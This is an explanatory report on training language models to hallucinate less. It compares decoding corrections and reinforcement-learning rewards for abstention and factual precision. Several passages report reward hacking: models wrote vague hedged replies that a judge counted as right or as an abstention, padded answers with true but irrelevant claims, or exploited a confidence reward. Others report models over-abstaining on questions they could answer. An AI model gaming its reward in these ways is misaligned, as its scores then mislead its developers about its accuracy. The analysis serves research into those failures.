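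Semantic entropy was also lower on fabrications that immediately followed another one. It fell from 0.37 to 0.26 nats for Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.26 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, and by 28 to 34 per cent across four models. A detector that flags only high entropy would therefore find the first fabrication more easily than the later ones, which outnumbered first fabrications by 10,900 to 2,858.

Part of the drop may come from how Chakrabarti adapted semantic entropy to single claims. The test took 25 new answers to the same prompt and sorted them into three groups by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. Suppose a model invents an opening in 1991 and adds that a Mayor Lindqvist cut the ribbon. If none of the 25 answers mentions Lindqvist, they all fall into the third group and the entropy is zero. The entropy is zero because every answer omits the mayor, not because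 the model is confident in the claim. The share of answers that support the claim would also be zero, which is a clear warning. For long answers, a developer should therefore use that share alongside the entropy or instead of it.

The comparison also covers only unsupported claims. If supported claims have even lower entropy, a threshold could still separate the two.

### Correcting the model with a stronger one

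Chakrabarti then tested whether reducing the uneven disagreement would prevent later fabrications. The stronger model ran alongside the smaller one. When the stronger model strongly favoured a token that the smaller one had underrated, the program lowered the probabilities of tokens whose δ was far from the average, while keeping the average fixed. It did this for a window of two tokens. The table shows the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer.

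| Model | Without the adjustment | With the best setting | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.4% | 21.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 60% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.6% | 39.4% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.4% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7% | 11.9% | 74% |

The number of claims per answer changed by less than 10 per cent and the length hardly changed, so the models didn't achieve this by saying less. The result is good evidence that errors made during decoding, and not only missing knowledge, contribute to later fabrications.

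But Chakrabarti acknowledges that these reductions are an upper bound. The best setting for each model was chosen afterwards from 12 combinations of timing and strength, and the Qwen3 and OLMo results rest on only about 20 answers per model, so the reductions are probably exaggerated. The experiment also included only answers in which the method had already found a point to correct.

Developers also could not deploy this method as it stands, because it needs the stronger model's probabilities at every token. A developer who can run that model throughout could have it write the answer instead, so any practical version would have to be cheaper or more accurate than doing that.

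## Rewards for short answers that a rule can check

Unlike decoding and selection, training by reward changes the model's weights so that it more often answers correctly or abstains. Short answers suit this training best because a program can compare an answer such as "14 May 1987" with a known answer using very little compute.

The training repeats four steps:

1. The model samples several answers to a question from the training set.
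2. A rule gives each answer a score, the *reward*.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable.
4. The adjusted model samples answers to the next questions.

Training with these rewards is a form of *reinforcement learning*. It works on the model's own answers, so it can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, and a model that never abstains can't learn from a reward for abstaining. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce answers that the developer supplies. If a model has never seen the opening date of the Kestrel Bridge, fine-tuning on "14 May 1987" may teach it that date, but it also teaches the model to produce a date whenever someone asks for one.

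### What a rule can check

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a typical rule-based reward. An answer earns 1 if it exactly matches the known answer, 0.1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is wrong. If the program can't extract an answer at all, the score is −0.2. A developer could also add a score for required terms. Each part misses some errors:

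| Part of the reward | Check on the bridge question | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | Is the answer "14 May 1987"? | Lucky guesses, false reasoning before a right answer, and mistakes in the answer key |
| Format | Is there an answer between the required tags? | Any false statement in the right place |
| Abstention | Does the reply contain "I don't know"? | Refusals of questions the model could have answered |
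| Required terms | Does the reply contain "1987" and "Halvorsen"? | False relations between the terms, such as "Halvorsen opened the bridge in 1987" |

A rule can also reject a correct answer. For example, "May 14th, 1987" fails an exact match if the reference answer writes the date differently, and during training the model gets the same score for it as for a wrong date.

### When guessing pays

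Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering pays when this is above zero, which rearranges to:

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 |

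In the earlier example without the passage, the model gave the most likely year a probability of 0.455. If such probabilities are accurate on average, guessing gets a higher average reward than abstaining when c is 0, and a lower one when c is 1.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading sets c to zero and so rewards guessing. If errors and abstentions both score nothing, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained fabrications. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked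 for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in each test question. For a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which is the same formula solved for c. The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but its formula gives 3, the figure in UNU's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*. Stating the threshold matters because the harm from an error depends on the task. The proposal is for tests, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. Training a model with one fixed penalty rewards it for learning only one threshold.

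A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and p is the probability of being right. If abstaining scores a instead of 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p exceeds (a + c)/(1 + c). Wang and colleagues used a = 0.1 and c = 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the guess has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right.

### Learning from a group of answers

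Most of the studies in this section use *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from the original model.

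Suppose the model responds to the question about the bridge's opening date four times, abstaining once and giving a wrong date three times. With c at 1, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The abstention has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so training makes abstention more likely on this question.

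If errors and abstentions both scored 0, all four rewards would equal the mean. Every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

The balance changes when the group contains right answers:

| Answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of the abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
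| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

GRPO reinforces an abstention when the group's mean reward is below zero, which happens when fewer than half of the attempted answers are right. One half is the threshold for c = 1, so GRPO applies that threshold to each question without anyone measuring the model's confidence.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a tiny reward for abstaining push the model as hard as a large penalty for errors when a group has no right answers. If abstaining earned 0.1 and errors 0, the rewards in the first group would be 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages would again be +1.73 and −0.58.

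### The hallucination tax

Training for mathematical reasoning usually rewards only right answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects models' willingness to decline unanswerable questions. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems with PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of a group average, and then tested them on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 per cent of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell, and the researchers call this drop the hallucination tax.

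They then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The model o3-mini wrote these by deleting a condition, making it vague or contradicting it. One problem gives the average of a run of consecutive integers after one has been erased, but it has no unique answer because it omits the starting number. The model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while the one trained on the mixture replied that it didn't know.

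| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics, declined | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, declined | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| School mathematics, correct | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC 2023), correct | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

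The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed at 10 per cent and needed 30 per cent. The figure of 99 per cent on factual questions is hard to interpret because all the answerable tests were in mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well. The training data also contained mistakes. In a sample the researchers checked, about 13 per cent of the modified problems did not meet their standard. Some of these may still have been solvable, and training on those would teach a model to decline questions it could answer.

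Later studies found the same loss of abstention on factual questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded only correct answers to questions from Natural Questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 32.5 per cent to zero. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored abstention the same as an error, and it almost disappeared. Neither study is an exact replication, since both trained on factual questions rather than mathematics, but the same reward appears to be the cause.

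Wang and colleagues tested the remedy more directly. They took two models that had already had reasoning training and trained them further on unanswerable mathematics problems from the same dataset, along with trivia questions and some long-answer tasks. Before this further training, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 5.5 per cent of the dataset's unanswerable test problems and MiMo-7B declined 40.6 per cent. Afterwards, they declined between 74 and 84 per cent, depending on the model and the version of the training.

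The effect on factual questions fits the 10 per cent threshold. On SimpleQA, the original Qwen3-4B was right in only about 4 per cent of its attempts, so abstaining usually earned a higher reward than answering. In one version of the training, its wrong answers fell from 70.6 to 13.0 per cent of questions, and its right answers from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent. On TriviaQA, where the original model was right far more often, wrong answers fell from 65.9 to 28.9 per cent and right answers rose from 33.7 to 45.4 per cent.

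The models became more cautious before they gave many more right answers. MiMo-7B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its right answers rose only slightly. Most of that increase came later, so a developer who stops training as soon as the error rate levels off may miss much of the benefit.

### A penalty for wrong answers

TruthRL includes the penalty in the reward, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They compared this with prompting, two kinds of fine-tuning, and a two-way reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. One kind of fine-tuning used the known answers. The other, R-Tuning, sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the known answer with "I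 don't know" if none of them was right. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama 3.1 8B. Abstentions make up the remainder to 100 per cent.

| Method | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with retrieved text | Wrong, with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuning on known answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
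| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

With retrieved text, TruthRL answered 63 per cent of the questions and got about 30 per cent of those wrong. Prompting answered 92 per cent and got 59 per cent of those wrong. TruthRL also gave more right answers than prompting, so it did more than decline hard questions. Per hundred questions, the two-way reward gave about 8 more right answers than TruthRL and 29 more wrong ones. The two-way reward is better only if a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

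Most of the abstentions were appropriate. On a subset of CRAG that hardly any method could answer, TruthRL abstained on 84.5 per cent of questions and got the rest wrong, whereas the model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong. TruthRL also did not lower accuracy on school mathematics, which it wasn't trained on. It scored 84.6 per cent, against 83.0 for prompting, while the R-Tuning model declined 91 per cent of the problems. The improvement was smaller for a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B. With retrieved text, its average share of wrong answers fell from 28.6 to 21.0 per cent, and its share of right answers stayed at about 51 per cent.

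Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The next table gives the results on CRAG, with the threshold that each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The model's behavior changed in the direction that the thresholds predict. The paper concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but it ranks the three settings by right answers minus wrong answers, which also gives nothing for abstaining. If each abstention were worth half a point, the third setting would score 51.6 and the second 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are in the actual task.

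Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of answer pairs worked much less well, and the same model still got an average of 51.1 per cent of questions wrong. Refreshing the pairs between rounds reduced the error rate to 31.7 per cent by the third round, but the rate rose again in the fourth.

In these experiments a language model judged whether each answer agreed with the known one. When the researchers replaced this judge with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96 per cent of CRAG questions and got none right. A likely reason is that the threshold applies to the chance that the checker marks an answer right, which can be lower than the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time and the rule recognises 60 per cent of its right answers. The rule then accepts 42 per cent of its answers, and with c at 1 the model gets a higher expected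 reward by abstaining. Wang and colleagues used exact matching without this collapse, perhaps because their threshold was only 10 per cent.

### The abstention trap

A three-way reward can make a model abstain too often even when the checker works well. Gao and colleagues applied the TruthRL reward to Natural Questions and found that abstention rose quickly early in training while accuracy fell. In the worst case, with 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. Every answer in a group then received the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and the model could not recover.

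This happens because, early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only errors and abstentions, like the group in the first GRPO example. Abstaining has a positive advantage in all of these groups as long as it scores higher than an error, so lowering its reward doesn't help unless the two scores are equal. The model moves toward abstaining before it has had much chance to find the right answers it could give.

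KARL makes the reward depend on whether the group contains a right answer:

| Group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answers | – | +1 | −1 |

The training also has two stages. In the first, half the questions use this reward and the other half use an ordinary one, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under the ordinary reward, groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect, so the model can improve its recall without learning to abstain more often. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward, which turns the remaining errors into abstentions.

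The mixture in the first stage matters because the model stopped abstaining altogether when all the questions used the ordinary reward. The second stage then couldn't bring abstention back, because there were no examples of it left to reward. The questions also have to be hard enough. After training on questions it already answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time, the model abstained on 0.5 per cent of the test and got 51 per cent wrong.

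| Model | Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompting | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right answers only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
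| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL gave more right answers than prompting and far fewer wrong ones. Its advantage over the fixed reward is less clear. KARL ranks first for both models on Gao and colleagues' reliability score, which penalises heavy abstention. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, KARL scores slightly higher than the fixed reward for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). Qwen answered more questions under KARL than under the fixed reward, but more than half of the additional answers were wrong.

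This is because the reward treats abstaining as an error whenever at least one of the sampled answers is right. The experiments sampled eight answers per question, so a model that gets a question right only 10 per cent of the time still has a 57 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer. KARL therefore encourages answers to some questions that the model usually gets wrong. It suits tasks where missing answers are a serious problem, and a fixed penalty is safer where wrong answers are.

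The same experiments revealed a form of reward hacking. When a single judge sorted replies into right, wrong and abstaining, the model learned to write vague replies, such as "Possibly 1987, but I don't know for certain" to the bridge question. The judge could count such a reply as right if the date was correct and as an abstention if it wasn't, so the model avoided the penalty either way. Gao and colleagues fixed this with a plain text match that counts any reply containing an expression such as "I don't know" as an abstention. The judge then grades only the remaining replies.

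### Rewards for stated confidence and steady entropy

Another approach has the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, reward the match between confidence and correctness:

reward = (2 × correct − 1) × (2 × confidence − 1)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.8 and a wrong answer loses 0.8.

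This formula rewards extreme confidence rather than accurate probabilities. If the chance of being right is 70 per cent, the expected reward is 0.4 × (2 × confidence − 1), which is highest at a stated confidence of 1. If the chance is below 50 per cent, the best strategy is to state 0. A model could even earn the full reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. A squared penalty, −(confidence − correct)², encourages accurate probabilities because its expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Discouraging obviously wrong answers requires a separate reward for right ones.

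The method also penalises entropy spikes. The program calculates how many standard deviations the highest token entropy in the reasoning lies above the average, and subtracts any excess over 1.5 from the reward. In the bridge example, a year with an entropy of 1.25 nats among tokens that average 0.05 would be a clear spike. The model can remove the spike by recalling the correct date or by becoming certain of "1991". The penalty is the same in both cases, but the second would remove a useful warning sign.

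The evidence is thin. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 100 mathematics problems and tested it on another 100. Accuracy rose from 34 to 37 per cent, and the average gap between confidence and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.29. They report the accuracy gain as statistically significant, but even if training had corrected three answers and made none wrong, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in four. The share of replies in the required format also rose from 52 to 96 per cent, which could explain the whole accuracy gain if the scoring program couldn't read some of the answers given before training.

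### Rewards for individual reasoning steps

A reward for the final answer also rewards whatever reasoning came before it. Suppose a model reasons, "The bridge carries four lanes, so it must date from the 1980s. The passage gives 1987", and answers "1987". The passage does not support the first sentence of the reasoning, but the answer is right, so training makes the whole text more likely.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that this is common in small reasoning models. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B questions along with news articles that contained the answers. The articles supported 67 per cent of the model's answers, but only 6 per cent of its chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. Many of those sentences had little to do with the answer. When the researchers counted only the steps that mattered most, 39 per cent of the chains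 were fully supported. During ordinary GRPO training, the model's answers became more faithful while its reasoning became less so.

Their method, FaithRL, scores the reasoning sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. HHEM, the entailment scorer described earlier, compares each sentence of the reasoning with the source.
3. At the first unsupported sentence, the program cuts the text, keeps the supported part and has the model continue from there.
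4. If the final answer is wrong, every token in the reasoning gets −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one −1.

The third step provides two versions for training that begin the same way, so the difference in their rewards applies to the part where they differ. This step was the most important component. Removing it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of faithful answers from 79.8 to 67.2 per cent.

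Scoring each sentence allows a new kind of reward hacking, in which the model earns reward for true statements that contribute nothing, such as "The passage is about a bridge". FaithRL therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as sentences keep repeating an earlier one, and another for repeated phrases. Neither penalty would apply to irrelevant facts that are all different.

The next table gives averages over five question sets with source texts. "Faithful" is the share of answers that a language-model judge found supported, and F1 measures word overlap with the known answer.

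| Model | Training | Faithful | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Ordinary GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary GRPO | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GRPO barely changed the F1 score but made the answers noticeably less faithful. FaithRL avoided that loss, but its answers were only slightly more faithful than the untrained model's. The reasoning improved more. In the reasoning behind correct answers to the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0 to 7.5 per cent for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3 to 5.4 per cent for Qwen. Training Qwen with FaithRL took 29 GPU hours, compared with 36 for ordinary GRPO, because the model generated far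 fewer tokens.

Scoring the reasoning doesn't always help. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding a reasoning-quality score to the TruthRL reward. On CRAG, right answers minus wrong answers came to 37.2 points without the score and between 35.6 and 37.0 with it. They scored each chain of thought as a whole, so the reward didn't identify which sentence was wrong. Their model was also several times larger than those in the FaithRL experiments, and larger models in the same families made fewer unfaithful statements to begin with.

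## Rewards for long answers made of many claims

A rule can check a date such as "14 May 1987" against a known answer, but it can't check a three-paragraph history of a bridge that way. Two good histories may include different facts, so there is no single text to match. An overall score from a language model isn't a safe substitute, because a fluent and thorough answer can score highly while being partly false. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on such scores in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, and the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. Rewards for long answers therefore have to compare the text with evidence.

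### Checking claims during training

VeriScore extracts the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence on each, which takes about two minutes per answer. It was designed for testing finished models, but Chen and colleagues at Meta wanted to use it as a reward after finding that two reasoning models were less precise than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their training run had 3,920 questions with four sampled answers each, and checking all 15,680 answers one after another would take about 22 days.

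The researchers sped up the checking by processing all of an answer's sentences at once, then all its claims, and by running the searches in parallel. This cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or less than 22 hours for the whole run, but the checking alone used 32 GPUs.

To reduce the work, Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each question before training. During training, a model compared each whole answer with extracts from those pages in one pass, without splitting it into claims. This method processed two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time.

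### The Meta reward

The reward that Chen and colleagues at Meta designed has three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × P

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

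The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second rewards detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. The third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful.

Suppose a user asks for an account of the Kestrel Bridge, and the checker has a full article about it. A short, safe answer contains two claims, both supported. A long answer contains ten claims, six of them supported. The judge prefers only the long answer to the reference.

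| Part of the reward | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| F / (T + 1) | 2/3 = 0.667 | 6/11 = 0.545 |
| log(1 + F) | 1.099 | 1.946 |
| P | 0 | 1 |
| Total with λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.645 |
| Total with λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 0.678 | 0.665 |
| Total with λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 0.777 | 0.840 |

With the largest weight on detail, the answer with four fabrications gets the higher reward.

As a side effect, the 1 in the denominator makes the precision term give some credit for length. A single supported claim scores only 1/2, while nine score 9/10. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value only if the probability that the evidence supports the claim is above F / (T + 1). That threshold is 67 per cent for the short answer and 95 per cent for an answer with twenty claims, all supported. The term therefore encourages a model to extend a very short answer, but added claims must be more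 likely to be supported as the answer gets longer and more accurate.

### What each term contributed

The Meta experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model first learned a reasoning format from its own most precise answers, then trained with GRPO, which compares each sampled answer with other answers to the same question. The table gives averages over six long-form benchmarks. "Preferred" is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

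| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
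| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision plus detail gave the highest precision and many more supported claims than the original model, yet the judge preferred the resulting answers only 36.9 per cent of the time. The model had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

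The relevance term fixed most of this, but precision was 1.6 points lower than with the precision-only reward. Chen and colleagues chose that version as their main model, so the headline rise in precision from 45.0 to 68.1 per cent comes from a reward that gives the detail term zero weight.

A model trained by direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers that differed in precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8 per cent, but won only 37.8 per cent of comparisons. Since GRPO with the precision reward alone won 43.5 per cent, the relevance term probably accounts for more of the main model's advantage than the switch to GRPO.

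Even after training, about a third of the claims were unsupported. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9 to 47.1 per cent, so more than half the claims were still unsupported. No people checked the results. The final test used the original VeriScore with different models from those in the training reward. This reduces the risk that the gain comes from one checker's mistakes, but both versions follow the same procedure and may share some errors.

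### One mark for the whole answer

*Binary retrieval-augmented reward*, or Binary RAR, is the method that Chen, Asai and colleagues developed. It has only two values:

reward = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise

An account of the bridge gets 0 if it wrongly gives the opening year as 1991, however good the rest is. It can still get 1 if it leaves out the designer, because an omission isn't an error under the checker's instructions.

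Binary RAR penalises an answer only when the retrieved evidence contradicts it. If no retrieved page mentions what the bridge cost, an answer that invents a cost of "£40 million" also gets 1, whereas VeriScore would count that claim as unsupported. The advantage of binary RAR is that a failed search doesn't lower the reward for a true claim.

### Why the model doesn't always abstain

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so a model that always abstained would get the full reward. What counts against this is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the original model. Training tries to maximise

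expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the trained model, π₀ the original one and β the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. To find the best π, take the derivative with respect to each π(y), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, and set it to zero. The solution is

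π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Because r is either 0 or 1, every answer that passes the check has its probability multiplied by the same amount. Training to this optimum removes wrong answers but doesn't change the balance between right answers and abstentions.

Suppose that, when asked about the opening date, the original model is right 40 per cent of the time, abstains 10 per cent and is wrong 50 per cent:

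| Model | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Expected reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 |
| Removes only wrong answers | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1 | ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 |

The last two models get the same reward, but the one that keeps answering has changed less from the original model. If the original model were never right on this question, only abstentions would pass, and the optimal model would always abstain on it. The same reward can therefore lead a model to answer some questions and abstain on others.

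This protection is weak at the paper's settings. With β at 0.001, the value for Qwen3-8B, the two models in the example score 0.9977 and 0.9993 after the penalty, a difference of only 0.0016. How often the model abstains before training probably matters too, because a model that seldom abstains produces few abstentions for GRPO to reinforce, and a right answer in the same group is reinforced just as strongly. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10 per cent on any test of general usefulness.

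The optimum also favours shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a five-claim answer passes 77 per cent of the time and a twenty-claim answer 36 per cent. With a small β, a model that originally wrote both lengths equally often would write the shorter one 68 per cent of the time at the optimum. In the paper's test of the penalty, a β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B model still used 0.001, while Qwen3-4B used 0.003, so developers will probably need to tune β for each model.

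### Results of Binary RAR

The next table compares rewards for Qwen3-8B. Long answers come from two benchmarks, and short answers come from PopQA (factual questions) and GPQA (difficult science questions). AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed set of answers. The last column averages AlpacaEval and nine other tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and code.

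| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong, short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR reduced the rate of false claims by about 39 per cent relative to the original model, mainly by leaving claims out. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the trained model made about 16 fewer incorrect claims per biography.

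On short questions, the model was prompted to say "I don't know" when uncertain. After training, it did so on 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions and 27.5 per cent of GPQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 per cent on PopQA and from 50.0 to 28.3 per cent on GPQA. Right answers, calculated from the published rates, fell from about 20 to 18 per cent on PopQA and from about 49 to 44 per cent on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the model had learned to abstain more often without losing its knowledge of the facts.

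The usefulness tests are not fully independent, because the researchers used them to decide when to stop training. The comparison may also be unfair to the VeriScore model, which had lost 23 per cent on AlpacaEval by the checkpoint in the table. An earlier checkpoint might have kept more of its usefulness. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the two methods differed much less in usefulness, with ten-test averages of 58.2 for Binary RAR and 57.5 for the VeriScore reward. But Binary RAR's lead on false claims was larger, with a rate of 37.7 per cent against 46.9 per cent for the VeriScore reward.

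### The case for and against graded rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that graded rewards invite hacking because a model can raise its score a little at a time without becoming more accurate. It can add true but irrelevant claims, replace details with safe generalities, or adopt a style that the checker happens to score higher. Under Binary RAR, adding true but irrelevant claims doesn't change the reward, whether the answer already passes or contains an error.

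The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from combining a strict yes-or-no mark with a judgement of the whole answer. Using only two reward values wasn't enough, since in the same study a VeriScore reward that gave 1 to any answer scoring above 0.5 still made the model less useful. A 0-to-10 accuracy rating from the Binary RAR checker also made it less useful.

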